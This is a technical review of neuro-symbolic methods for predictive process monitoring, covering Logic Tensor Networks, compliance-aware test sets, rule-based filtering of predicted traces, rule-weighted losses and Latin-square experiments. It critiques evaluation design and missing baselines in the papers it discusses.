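De Santis and colleagues use a test set they call compliance-aware, which combines cases picked at random from the log with extra cases whose recorded outcome agrees with the rules. They present it as measuring how well models adapt to new rules that the historical data may not represent. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, used the same kind of test for the method with weighting and pruning.

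The scores are good evidence that a network can follow rules the group taught it, but weak evidence of anything more, because the group used the same rules to train the network and to select the extra test cases. Ordinary code that applies those rules might do as well or better, and neither paper includes that comparison.

### Scores in the first paper

In the first paper, the group set aside 20% of each log for testing and used six rules per log. The cases they added were compliant with these rules. For example, if a rule predicts that patients over 60 who wait more than two hours for antibiotics will have complications, a 70-year-old who waited three hours and had complications counts as compliant, because the record matches the rule's conclusion. The same patient without complications doesn't count. "Compliant" is a slightly odd word here, since it means that the rule's prediction was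 correct, not that anyone obeyed it.

The table gives F1 scores on this test set, averaged over five training runs. LTN stands for Logic Tensor Network.

| Model | Sepsis | BPIC2012 | BPIC2017 | Traffic fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 71.6 | 52.5 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| LSTM, rule features as inputs | 70.5 | 51.8 | 62.2 | 77.1 |
| LSTM, semantic loss | 69.7 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 77.5 |
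| LSTM, LTN without rules | 71.3 | 53.6 | 70.9 | 76.5 |
| LSTM, LTN with rules | 91.2 | 62.6 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 73.7 | 56.2 | 68.9 | 78.2 |
| Transformer, rule features as inputs | 67.0 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, semantic loss | 67.7 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
| Transformer, LTN without rules | 74.5 | 57.5 | 74.2 | 76.9 |
| Transformer, LTN with rules | 92.1 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 80.2 |

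The LTN without rules is the control for the effect of the rules. On Sepsis, it scores about the same as ordinary training, so the rules account for nearly all of the gain of 18 to 20 points. On BPIC2017, the Transformer gains 6.5 points over ordinary training, but 5.3 of those come from switching to an LTN and only 1.2 from adding the rules. On traffic fines, the rules add a little over 3 points.

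Adding rule features to the inputs lowered the score in seven of eight comparisons. This fits the problem described earlier, that a network learns from the old outcomes what such a feature means.

Semantic loss gave mixed results. It lowered both Sepsis scores, but on BPIC2012 it brought the Transformer to within 0.4 points of the LTN with rules. Both of those BPIC2012 scores have standard deviations of about 2 points. On Sepsis, semantic loss and the LTN with rules differ by more than 20 points, which is surprising because both methods in effect give covered patients an extra label taken from the rule. A low weight on the semantic loss would be enough to explain the gap. De Santis and colleagues attribute the method's inconsistent gains to the loss acting only as a regulariser, a mild extra pressure during training.

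They also compared the three injection points in the Transformer version, testing feature expansion alone, output refinement alone, and combinations up to the full model. Output refinement consistently gave the largest improvement. Feature expansion helped much less, both in prediction and in compliance, and the parallel rules added a little on top of output refinement. Output refinement is the only one of the three methods that pushes the prediction towards a rule's conclusion, and that conclusion is the right answer in every extra test case. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that output refinement teaches rules better in general.

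The group measured the compliance rate separately. The LTN with rules scored high even where compliant training cases were scarce. Ordinary networks came close to it on BPIC2017 but did badly on Sepsis and BPIC2012. The compliance rate doesn't depend on the recorded outcome, so it is more direct evidence than F1 that the injected rules changed the network's behaviour, though only for the rules it was taught.

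### Scores in the two-stage paper

The table gives the F1 scores from the two-stage paper on its own version of the test.

| Model | Sepsis | BPIC2012 | BPIC2017 | Traffic fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 73.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 76.9 |
| LSTM, all rules at full weight | 37.5 | 34.6 | 64.5 | 42.4 |
| LSTM, two-stage | 90.0 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 74.7 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 76.9 |
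| Transformer, all rules at full weight | 30.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 42.7 |
| Transformer, two-stage | 87.4 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

The two-stage method beats ordinary training in all eight comparisons. But De Santis and colleagues overstate some of the gains they highlight by comparing the two-stage Transformer with the ordinary LSTM. When both models are Transformers, the gain falls from 10.52 points to 8.6 on BPIC2012 and from 10.06 to 6.9 on BPIC2017. The results for this test also leave out the LTN without rules, which, judging by the first paper, could achieve much of the BPIC2017 gain.

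The group sees a trend in which rules help most where compliant training cases are scarcest, but four logs are too few to establish it, particularly since they also differ in size and in their rules. Sepsis has the smallest share of compliant training cases and the largest gain, as the trend predicts, but traffic fines, where 39.67% of training cases were compliant, gained far less than BPIC2017, where 62.7% were.

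The sepsis log is also small. *Sepsis Cases* (Mannhardt, 2016) contains records of about 1,000 hospital stays, so a 20% test set has about 200 patients. The two-stage LSTM's accuracy was 10 points higher than the ordinary LSTM's, or about 20 patients. The reported standard deviations measure variation between training runs and don't include the additional variation from using a different sample of patients.

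### How absent the rules were

The training data does include compliant cases. For the first paper, the group reports that their share is 13.09% in BPIC2012 and 43.92% in BPIC2017, and for Sepsis it gives 3.18% in one place and 4.55% in another. The corresponding figures in the two-stage paper are 4% for Sepsis, 18.25% for BPIC2012 and 62.7% for BPIC2017. A network trained on the BPIC2017 records alone could therefore learn much of what the rules require.

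The low shares on the other two logs are hard to interpret because they depend on both how often a rule applies and how often it is followed when it does. If a rule applies to 5% of patients and is followed for 90% of them, 4.5% of all cases are compliant. The share is also 4.5% if the rule applies to 45% of patients and is followed for 10% of them. Only the second example, in which the rule is usually broken when it applies, resembles the hospital's problem with the seven-day rule. To tell the two apart, a reader would need the compliance rate among the cases to which each rule applies.

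Part of the scarcity comes from how the group split the data. In the two-stage paper, 32.3% of the Sepsis test cases are compliant, against 4% of the training cases. If the test set holds 200 of 1,000 patients, it has about 65 compliant patients and the training set has about 32. The test set would then hold two thirds of the compliant patients, whereas a random split would have put about 19 of them there.

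Taking compliant patients out of training affects the comparison because it leaves behind the ones who contradict the rules. Suppose another 50 patients meet a rule's condition but have the opposite outcome, and 40 of them are in the training set. Outcomes then match the rules for 97 of 147 covered patients (66%) in the whole log, but for only 32 of 72 (44%) in the training set. An ordinary network would learn to predict the opposite of what the rules call for, although most of the hospital's covered patients fit the rules. The split is a reasonable way to imitate a rule that people seldom followed, but it also means that the ordinary networks' low scores partly reflect which patients the group withheld from them.

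### Selecting cases that agree with the rules

The bigger problem is that any model that follows the rules will do well on the extra cases, even if the rules are wrong. Suppose a researcher makes up a rule that patients who arrive on a Tuesday go to intensive care, teaches it to a network, and adds to the test set Tuesday patients who really did go to intensive care. The network will do better on those patients than a network without the rule. Only the random cases can show that the rule is wrong, because they include Tuesday patients who did not need intensive care. Each compliant case the researcher adds reduces the random cases' share of the score.

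Something close to this happened on BPIC2012 when the group changed the test. With all rules at full weight, the Transformer in the two-stage paper had an accuracy of 47.5% on the split by date, about 5 points below ordinary training, and 63.6% on the compliance-aware test, about 7 points above it. Since 61.9% of the compliance-aware test set is compliant, a model that always predicted what the rules call for would get at least 61.9% right. The LSTM version fell from 54.5% on the split by date to 47.6% on the compliance-aware test, so the new test doesn't raise the accuracy of every model that trains on rules at full weight.

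In *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) give a cleaner demonstration because they changed the mix of test cases but kept the same trained model. Their network predicts cardiovascular disease from 11 patient features. The rule is that higher systolic blood pressure means higher risk. After training, users can adjust how strongly the rule influences a prediction by setting a control between 0 and 1.

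Seo and colleagues sorted patients by whether their records fit the rule. A record fits if the patient has a pressure of at least 129.5 and the disease, or a pressure below 129.5 and no disease. Only 30% of patients in the training data fit the rule, and on held-out patients from the same mix, the model's error rose steadily as the researchers strengthened the rule. When they tested the same model on a group in which 77% fit, the error fell steadily as the rule was strengthened. In a group in which 40% fit, a rule strength of about 0.5 worked best.

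Seo and colleagues use the control to adapt a model to a new population and report results for several mixes. De Santis and colleagues report one enriched mix per log. Varying the share of compliant cases from zero upwards would show how much of the gain depends on that share.

### The missing baseline

The natural competitor is an ordinary network plus code that enforces the rules. Its score is easy to estimate. Let $c$ be the share of compliant cases in the test set and $a$ the ordinary network's accuracy on the rest. If the code gets every compliant case right and never does harm elsewhere, the combined accuracy is

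$$c + (1 - c)\,a$$

For Sepsis, $c$ is 0.323, so an accuracy of 85% elsewhere gives $0.323 + 0.677 \times 0.85$, or about 90%. The two-stage networks scored 91.5% and 89.2%.

The 85% is probably a little low, since the ordinary networks reached 88.7% and 90.1% on the Sepsis log when it was split by date. The next table uses the accuracies from the split by date for $a$ and covers the two logs for which De Santis and colleagues give the share of compliant test cases.

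| Log and network | Ordinary training | Two-stage | Ordinary plus code (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, LSTM | 81.5 | 91.5 | 92.3 |
| Sepsis, Transformer | 82.7 | 89.2 | 93.3 |
| BPIC2012, LSTM | 53.9 | 62.9 | 81.9 |
| BPIC2012, Transformer | 56.2 | 68.2 | 81.8 |

On Sepsis, the code scores roughly the same as the two-stage method. On BPIC2012 it scores much higher, because the two-stage networks seem to misclassify many compliant cases. If their accuracy on the other cases is also the same as on the split by date, they classify only about 64% (LSTM) and 70% (Transformer) of the compliant cases correctly. On Sepsis, the same calculation gives 96% for the two-stage LSTM and 66% for the ordinary LSTM.

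These estimates favour the code because they assume that the rules never misfire. A rule misfires when its condition holds but the recorded outcome is the opposite, and the random part of the test set may contain such cases. For every 1% of test cases where a rule misfires and the ordinary network would have been right, the code loses one percentage point of accuracy. On Sepsis, misfires in 1% of the test cases would put the LSTM with code below the two-stage LSTM. On BPIC2012 it would take about 19%, which is possible if the records do contradict the rules.

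But misfires can also lower a trained model's score, because a model that follows the rule makes the same error as the code. A model that predicts the recorded outcome gains a point by breaking the rule. This scoring suits a rule that only describes what tends to happen, since a good model should predict the exceptions. It is wrong for a regulation, because it rewards non-compliance. The group's test scores both kinds of rule this way.

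De Santis and colleagues say in the first paper that they left out hard enforcement because it "acts as an oracle", imposing the rules after prediction without shaping what the network learns. They argue that their own method lets the network learn under uncertainty and noise without outside corrections.

The word "oracle" usually describes a method with access to information that a real predictor wouldn't have, such as the correct answer. Code that applies the antibiotics rule uses only the patient's age, the waiting time and the rule, all of which the group also used in training. It resembles an oracle only on the extra test cases, where the group has already checked that the rule gives the right answer. The code's unfair advantage comes from the test set, and the trained network shares it to the extent that it learned the rules.

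Their point about noise is more persuasive. A network that weighs a rule against the rest of a patient's record could learn to discount the rule where it is unreliable, which fixed code can't do. But this is a reason to run the comparison, because if training has this advantage, the trained network should be more accurate than fixed code on the cases where the rule is wrong.

Other researchers have compared the two approaches. The benchmark *GLUECons* (2023) covers both methods that apply rules only at test time and methods that train with them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction* (2021), a study of extracting facts from text, models trained with semantic loss beat ordinary models with rules applied at test time, whatever the amount of labelled data. Earlier work from 2007 had found rules at test time more important.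 *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference, which is that the best model under a constraint generally differs from the best unconstrained model with the constraint added afterwards. Training with rules might well have won on the four logs, but we can't tell from the published scores.

### Why full-weight rules work in one paper and fail in the other

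In the first paper, an LSTM-based LTN with rules scores 91.2 on Sepsis, with no weighting or pruning. In the two-stage paper, what appears to be the same method scores 37.5 on the same kind of test. The ordinary LSTMs score 71.6 and 73.3 in the two papers, so the data and the basic networks can't be very different. The first paper's method doesn't use the two-stage procedure and scores about as well as the two-stage method on all four logs, but the group concludes in the later paper that the procedure is essential.

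Early stopping is one possible explanation. In the first paper, the group trained for up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and stopped early based on performance on validation cases. If a network began to predict the same outcome for everyone, its validation score would drop, and training could stop before the problem got worse. For the two-stage method, De Santis and colleagues list 5 epochs of pretraining and 50 of fine-tuning. They don't say how long they trained the network with full-weight rules or whether they used early stopping for it.

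The rules may also have changed. The compliant share of the training data rose from 13.09% to 18.25% on BPIC2012 and from 43.92% to 62.7% on BPIC2017, so the group must have changed the rules, the split or the way of counting. If most of the later Sepsis rules require the same outcome, predicting that outcome for every patient would satisfy them. The two-stage paper doesn't list the rules, so readers can't check this.

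Another difference is that the full model in the first paper receives rule features as inputs. These mark the patients a rule applies to, which should help the network change its predictions for only those patients. But in the first paper's comparison of injection points, output refinement also worked well without these features, so their absence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The papers also use different sizes for the numerical codes that represent categories, 64 in the first and 32 in the second, but it is hard to see how that could account for a difference of more than 50 points.

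The group has published code for both papers. Running each paper's rules with the other's training settings would show whether the rules or the settings caused the collapse.

### Holding out whole rules

"Adapting to new rules" can mean two things that need different tests. The developers may teach the model a rule that is missing from the records, as with the hospital's seven-day rule, or the rule may be new to the model too.

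When a rule is new only in the sense that it is absent from the records, the tester should choose test cases by the rule's condition, regardless of outcome. For the antibiotics rule, that means including every patient over 60 in the test period who waited more than two hours, with or without complications. The right answer for each case is the recorded outcome if the rule is a claim about what happens to patients, or whatever the regulation requires if the rule is a regulation.

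To test a model on a new rule, the tester has to keep the whole rule out of training. An LTN has no input for a rule at test time, so it is never told the held-out rule. The group could train on five of the six rules, test on cases under the sixth, and repeat this for each rule. With four logs, that makes 24 held-out rules. Each needs three networks: one taught no rules, one taught the other five, and one taught all six. If the network taught five rules scores higher than the one taught none on cases under the sixth, something learned from the five has carried over. The difference between the scores of the networks taught five and six rules is the effect of teaching the sixth directly.

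There is little reason to expect that teaching a network some rules will help it much with rules held out of training. A rule that late antibiotics raise the risk of complications contains no information about oxygen saturation. Where rules overlap, an improvement on a held-out rule could also be misleading. If the network is taught a rule covering everyone who waited for antibiotics, holding out a rule for patients over 60 who waited has little effect, because the first rule already covers them. The tester would have to remove test cases that a taught rule also covers.

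Repeated cases cause a similar problem. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) examined five event logs, including BPIC2012 and part of BPIC2017. In all of them, more than 80% of the test prefixes had the same sequence of activities as some training prefix, with both random and date-based splits. A baseline that looks up the most common next activity for each prefix came within a few percentage points of a neural network. Exact repeats will be less common for outcome predictors that also use ages and waiting times, but the finding is another reason to include a simple baseline.

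*Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) recommends splitting the log by date and then removing test prefixes that also occur in the training set. On a log as small as Sepsis, this could leave very few test cases for any one rule.

Simulated logs avoid that shortage. Pfeiffer and colleagues generated logs for specific situations in which they knew the valid continuations, and found that existing models handled unseen prefixes well in almost all of them. Abb and colleagues describe a situation close to a change of rule, in which activity C follows B in 2022 but D follows B in 2023. Their training log includes a case from 2023, so a model can learn the new practice from the data. To test an absent rule, a researcher could delete that case, teach the model the change as a formula, and check whether it predicts D for cases from 2023. With a simulator,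 the researcher can repeat this for hundreds of rules and know the correct answer for every case, although the simulated processes will be simpler than a real hospital's.

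## Applying a rule to predictions instead of training it in

De Santis and colleagues trained a network to follow rules when predicting outcomes, but did not compare this with using code to correct an ordinary network's predictions. Researchers who predict the rest of a trace, event by event, have studied such corrections since 2017. Their methods apply the rule during prediction instead of training the network to follow it.

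### Filtering predicted continuations

In *An Eye into the Future*, Di Francescomarino, Ghidini and colleagues (2017) wanted to use facts about a case that a training log can't contain, such as an operating room being temporarily out of use. Retraining a network for every such fact is impractical, so they changed only the procedure that turns its predictions into a trace.

Di Francescomarino and colleagues use an LSTM that gives every possible next event a probability. The usual procedure appends the most likely event to the prefix, runs the network again, and repeats until the network predicts the end of the trace. Their method instead uses beam search, which extends several candidate traces at once and keeps only the most probable few after each step. It checks each finished candidate against the LTL rules and returns the first that complies.

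Suppose a patient has just had surgery, and the rule is that a check-up must eventually follow. The network gives pain relief a probability of 0.6 as the next event and a check-up 0.3. After pain relief, it gives 0.7 to the end of the trace and 0.3 to a check-up. After a check-up, it gives 0.8 to the end and 0.2 to pain relief. The leading candidates after two steps are then:

| Continuation after surgery | Probability | Status |
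| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain relief, end | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Finished, breaks the rule |
| Check-up, end | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Finished, complies |
| Pain relief, check-up | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Unfinished |
| Check-up, pain relief | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Unfinished |

A beam search with a width of two keeps the top two rows. The checker rejects the most likely continuation because it has no check-up, so the method returns "check-up, end".

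With a beam of one, the search would keep only pain relief, then only "pain relief, end", and have nothing left once the checker rejected it. Every trace the method returns complies, but sometimes it returns none. Checking only finished traces also wastes space in the beam. If the patient is allergic to a treatment, a candidate that includes it has already broken the rule but can stay in the beam until it ends. A newer method, *ABS* (2025), guides the beam search with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks a trace's progress towards satisfying the rule. The paper proves that this search returns a compliant sequence whenever one exists. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (2026) describes a softer correction that uses mined rules to reweight the network's probabilities at decision points. Users can set its strength anywhere from no influence to full control.

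Yeshchenko's (2017) master's thesis, *An Eye into the Future*, which shares its title with the group's paper, reports results on six logs. The score is the similarity between the predicted and the real continuation. It is 1 if they are identical, and falls with the number of events that must be inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped to turn one into the other. Networks of this period often got stuck repeating the same few events, so the method includes a separate correction for loops.

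| Event log | Usual procedure | With loop correction | With loop correction and rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental permits | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.070 |
| Helpdesk | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.831 |
| BPIC2011 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.274 |
| BPIC2012 | 0.071 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| BPIC2013 | 0.116 | 0.502 | 0.596 |
| BPIC2017 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.510 |

Most of the improvement on BPIC2012 and BPIC2013 comes from the loop correction. The rules helped most on the Helpdesk log, where the network had been ending traces too early and predicted an average of 1.4 more events when there were really 3. On the permit log, which has 381 kinds of activity in only 937 traces, the rules made the predictions much worse. The predicted continuations grew to 95 events, about three times the real length, probably because the search kept rejecting finished traces until a very long one happened to contain every required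 event. Only the last column uses beam search, and beam search wasn't tested alone, so it isn't clear how much of the change is due to the rules.

The test also favours the rules. Yeshchenko mined them from a tenth of the test traces, chose rules that held in around half of the test set, and scored the method only on traces where they held. The scores therefore measure how much correct information about the future helps, but not how wrong rules affect the predictions.

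### Predicting an activity that has never occurred

A filter can only choose among events that appear in the network's training log, but a new regulation may require something that nobody has done before. Suppose a new rule requires a carrier to destroy food if its container gets warmer than 10 degrees during transport. If the log contains no instance of goods being destroyed, the network can't predict that event at any beam width.

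*Predicting Unseen Process Behavior Based on Context Information from Compliance Constraints* (Chen, Winter and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) deals with this by replacing the network with a transition system, a map of the states a trace can be in, with a count of how often past traces moved from one state to the next. The method adds the new activity to the map wherever the rule calls for it, with a count of 1.

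In one example, the log has 100 traces that run A, B, E and 100 that run A, C. Two new rules require D to directly follow C and Y to eventually follow B. No trace in the log continues after A, C, so the model predicts D there with a probability of 100%. After A, B, the log has E 100 times and the model gives Y a count of 1, so it predicts E with a probability of 99%. It predicts Y only after E, where the old traces ended.

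The model therefore predicts the new activity only where the log has no common alternative. If hundreds of past patients took a different next step, the model would keep predicting that step. Chen and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the training log never violates the rules, so their method covers new activities but not rules that people used to ignore.

On simulated data with three rules, the additions raised accuracy from 25.0% to 81.5%. To test on real data, the researchers deleted every "Closed" event from the Helpdesk log and supplied a rule that "Closed" directly follows "Resolve ticket". Accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 45.0%, partly because they made up the rule and many real traces break it. The test traces were the training traces with "Closed" put back, so these figures don't show how the model would do on new tickets.

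For comparison, Chen and colleagues also added the new activities to the training traces and trained a Transformer on the result. The Transformer reached 84.4% on the Helpdesk log. If each of the 4,580 tickets closes once, "Closed" makes up over a fifth of all events, so the Transformer must have learned to predict this activity, which was missing from the original training log. On the simulated data it reached only 73.2%, less than the transition system. An "eventually" rule does not specify when the new activity happens, and most of the traces generated for training placed it where it never occurred in the test data.

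The advantage of adding the rule disappeared once the models could update on real traces with the new activities. The plain transition system then reached 86.5% on the simulated data, compared with 81.6% for the one with added rules, and both reached 70.5% on the Helpdesk log.

### How predictors cope with unfamiliar traces

Filtering works only if the network's probabilities stay sensible when a trace is unfamiliar. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested this in nine scenarios, each with a simple and an advanced version. They simulated 10,000 cases for each version and made sure the test prefixes were new in the respect being studied. They tested an LSTM, which receives only the activities, and a network called MPPN, which also receives details such as prices and the staff involved. The table gives accuracy in six of the advanced versions, first on the training prefixes and then on the new ones.

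| What was new in the prefix | LSTM | MPPN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of parallel activities, predicting what follows them | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Order of parallel activities, predicting the next of them | 55.8 → 53.2 | 57.5 → 48.1 |
| Number of repetitions in a loop, predicting what follows it | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.4 |
| Two activities never seen before | 88.5 → 75.0 | 99.8 → 56.1 |
| Combination of a known activity and a known price | 51.0 → 50.8 | 96.2 → 94.2 |
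| Price never seen before | 54.2 → 55.2 | 98.1 → 91.9 |

The LSTM does no better than chance when the next step depends on a price, because it has no access to prices. Accuracy is also low among parallel activities, where several answers are correct. In one example where any of four activities could come next, the LSTM gave each a probability between 22% and 30%. Having these probabilities is useful for a filter, which has to fall back on less likely events when it rejects the most likely one.

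The large drop for unknown activities matters more for new rules, because once a hospital starts a newly required activity, prefixes will contain it, and a network that hasn't been retrained may predict the following steps badly. A filter can remove continuations that break a rule, but it can't determine which of the remaining ones is likely. Combinations of changes can be harder still. When Pfeiffer and colleagues combined new orders and loops with unknown activities, staff and prices, MPPN's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 57.0%. The drop was smaller on real loan applications from BPIC2017, where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 81.2% on later prefixes that did not occur in training.

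In all of Pfeiffer and colleagues' tests, the process stayed the same over time and the right answers followed patterns in the training records. The results are good evidence that predictors can handle new traces under old rules, but not that predictors would follow a new rule they weren't given.

### Putting the rules into the loss

Mezini, Umili and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring*, use LTL rules to train the network that predicts the rest of a trace. They minimise

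$$L = \alpha L_{\mathcal{D}} + (1 - \alpha) L_\phi$$

where $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ measures disagreement with the recorded events, $L_\phi$ measures violation of the rules, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A lower $\alpha$ gives the rules more weight.

They propose two versions of $L_\phi$. The local version goes through a recorded trace of length $T$ and, at each step, adds up the probability $v_t$ that the network gives to events that would break the rules beyond repair:

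$$L_\phi^{\text{loc}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 - v_t)$$

One example is the trace "admission, surgery, blood test, check-up, end" with the rule that a check-up must eventually follow surgery. The only mistake that can't be repaired later is ending the trace after surgery but before the check-up. If the network gives "end" a probability of 0.15 right after surgery and 0.20 after the blood test, the loss is $-(\log 0.85 + \log 0.80)/5$, or about 0.077.

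For the global loss, the network generates complete continuations, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability that they comply with the rule. Three continuations with probabilities of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.02 give a loss of about 1.11. Ordinary sampling would block the gradient, so Mezini and colleagues use a smoothed form of sampling called Gumbel-Softmax. The global loss trains the network on its own predictions, as in real use, but it is noisier and takes more computation.

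They tested both versions on the sepsis log (39 rules), a log of closed IT problems (BPIC2013, 7 rules) and one of travel permits (BPIC2020, 56 rules). They mined the rules from the test set and removed every trace that violated any of them from both the training and test data. Then they replaced between 10% and 40% of the activities in the training traces with random ones. The table gives the results for Transformers at 40% noise, with $\alpha = 0.25$ for the local loss and $\alpha = 0.75$ for the global one. All figures are percentages, and similarity is again between the predicted and real continuations.

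| | Sepsis | BPIC2013 | BPIC2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training traces that comply | 4.4 | 34.9 | 4.8 |
| Compliance, no rules | 63.2 | 91.6 | 85.4 |
| Compliance, local loss | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| Compliance, global loss | 95.1 | 100 | 98.1 |
| Similarity, no rules | 68.3 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Similarity, local loss | 68.7 | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| Similarity, global loss | 70.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 |

Both losses greatly increase compliance, and the local loss does so without reducing similarity. Too much weight on the rules can lower similarity, though. With the global loss at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10% noise, an LSTM's predictions on the sepsis log always complied with the rules, but their similarity score was only 52.2%, compared with 73.9% without rules.

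The noise makes the rules look more absent from the data than they are. Although under 5% of the BPIC2020 training traces complied, the network trained without rules complied 85.4% of the time, because random errors mostly average out. When staff regularly ignore a rule, their violations are consistent and don't average out. Suppose every record in some situation has the same next event, and the rule forbids it. With the local loss, as with semantic loss, training then reaches a compromise between the records and the rule, which here gives the forbidden event a probability of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the network would therefore keep predicting it. An LSTM trained with the local loss at $\alpha = 0.95$ complied 98.8% of the time on the sepsis log at 40% noise, so the records can't have conflicted with the rules very strongly. Mezini and colleagues leave processes that change over time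 to future work.

### Choosing between filtering and training

Filtering gives a stronger guarantee than training. Even at 98.9% compliance, 11 of every 1,000 forecasts from a trained network would break a rule, while a filter lets none through. But filtering guarantees only that the forecast follows the rules. If hospital staff often ignore a rule, a compliant forecast of how many beds will be needed next week will be wrong.

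Changing a rule is also much easier with a filter, since the next prediction can use the new formula straight away. The Transformers that Mezini and colleagues trained with rules needed roughly 550 to 580 passes through the data, which is far too much work for a rule about one patient's allergy. Mezini and colleagues reply that companies often know the general rules of a process before they collect any data, so they may as well use them in training. That is reasonable for stable rules. However, a filter slows prediction, which was about four times slower on average in Yeshchenko's tests.

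It is less clear which approach predicts better. Training with rules can help a network discount errors in its records, which can improve even predictions that already comply. A filter would leave those predictions unchanged, but it also avoids the risk that a badly weighted loss will damage the network's other predictions. Mezini and colleagues compared their networks only with networks that had no rules at all, so an ordinary network with a filter might have matched them. The two approaches can also be combined, because a network trained on the rules gives compliant continuations more probability, and a narrow beam search is then less likely to miss them.

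A strict filter applies a wrong rule in every case, even when the records contradict it, until somebody deletes the rule. A trained network may follow the rule only partly if the records contradict it, but it may also follow a correct new regulation only partly for the same reason, and removing a rule from its weights requires retraining. If two rules contradict each other, Mezini and colleagues' loss function becomes a constant, and the network learns from the records as if it had no rules. A filter would reject every candidate and return nothing, which is easier to notice.

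## Whether a network learns what an injected rule means

A filter applies exactly the formula that its developers wrote. A network trained with a rule might learn more than the formula, such as how to apply the same idea to a case the rule doesn't mention, or it might learn less and give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The compliance rate on the taught rule can't distinguish these outcomes, so researchers have to test the network on cases the rule doesn't cover.

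### Teaching one or both rules of a puzzle

*Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano, 2020) uses Latin squares, which are $n \times n$ grids where each number from 1 to $n$ appears once in every row and column. The task is to complete a partly filled 10 × 10 square. The network receives the square as 1,000 yes/no inputs, one for each pairing of a cell with a number, and scores each of the 1,000 possible moves.

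The training examples are made by code that empties finished squares one random cell at a time. At each step, the remaining square becomes an input and the number just removed becomes the move to predict. Each square gives 100 examples, so 10,000 squares should give a million, but Silvestri and colleagues report about 730,000 after removing duplicates. If the squares are varied, duplicates should make up only about 1% of the examples, so the reported total probably includes only examples from the three quarters of the squares that they used for training.

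To inject rules, they add a second term to the ordinary loss $H$:

$$L = H\Big(\frac{f(x)}{Z}, y\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \big(C_j(x) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the network's score for move $j$, $Z$ makes the scores sum to 1, and $y$ is the recorded move. $C_j(x)$ is 0 if the move would immediately break a taught rule and 1 otherwise. The second term therefore pushes the scores of forbidden moves towards 0 and the scores of all other moves towards 1. One network trained without this term. A second trained with the row rule and the rule that a cell can hold only one number, and a third trained with those two rules and the column rule.

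The network makes one move, and a solver that has all the rules then tries to complete the square. The feasibility score is the share of moves after which the solver succeeds. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because many moves are correct and the recorded move is only the one the code happened to remove. Feasibility is stricter than compliance. Suppose the top row of a 3 × 3 square is 1, 2 and an empty cell. Putting a 3 at the right-hand end of the middle row breaks neither rule, but the empty cell then can't be filled, because its row needs a 3 and its column already has one.

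Random moves were almost never feasible. The network without rules did far better, though its score dropped noticeably when about 60% of the square was full. Adding both rules raised feasibility further, and the row rule alone produced about half that gain. When Silvestri and colleagues cut the training set to 50,000 examples, the network with both rules got only slightly worse, while the one without rules got much worse.

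They also tried filtering out rule-breaking moves at test time, a comparison missing from the work on business processes. The filter hardly helped any of the trained networks, so in this experiment training with rules worked better than adding a filter to an ordinary network. The filter checks only whether a move breaks a rule immediately, so it can't catch dead ends like the one above.

Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2021) published a revised version under the same title, with less favourable results. With 10,000 squares, the rules lowered feasibility on 7 × 7 puzzles and helped noticeably only on 12 × 12 ones. The rule term rewards dead ends as long as they break no rule immediately, and with plenty of data the network can do better by learning from the squares alone. The rules helped a lot with only 100 squares, but Silvestri and colleagues conclude that training with them tends to be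 redundant if the same check can run at test time.

In another test, the networks filled whole squares from scratch. The table gives the average number of row and column violations per finished square.

| Size | Random | No rules, 10,000 squares | Both rules, 10,000 squares | No rules, 100 squares | Both rules, 100 squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 29 / 29 | 11 / 9 | 4 / 3 | 20 / 20 | 4 / 4 |
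| 10 × 10 | 61 / 61 | 28 / 25 | 8 / 7 | 52 / 53 | 7 / 7 |
| 12 × 12 | 88 / 88 | 56 / 53 | 22 / 30 | 70 / 76 | 17 / 20 |

The rules made up for nearly all the missing data. But a typical 10 × 10 square still had 14 or 15 violations, so even a network taught both rules doesn't reliably follow them over a long series of moves.

### What the row rule teaches about columns

The column rule is the row rule with columns in place of rows, but the share of the gain in feasibility achieved by the network taught only about rows doesn't show that a network can extend the rule to columns. Dead ends usually involve rows and columns together, as in the 3 × 3 example, so a network can avoid some of them by handling rows better while learning nothing new about columns.

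The 2021 results with 100 squares are more informative. The row-only network's moves were about as feasible as random moves with the row violations filtered out. Random moves contain no information about columns, so the network seems to have learned little about columns from either the row rule or the 100 squares.

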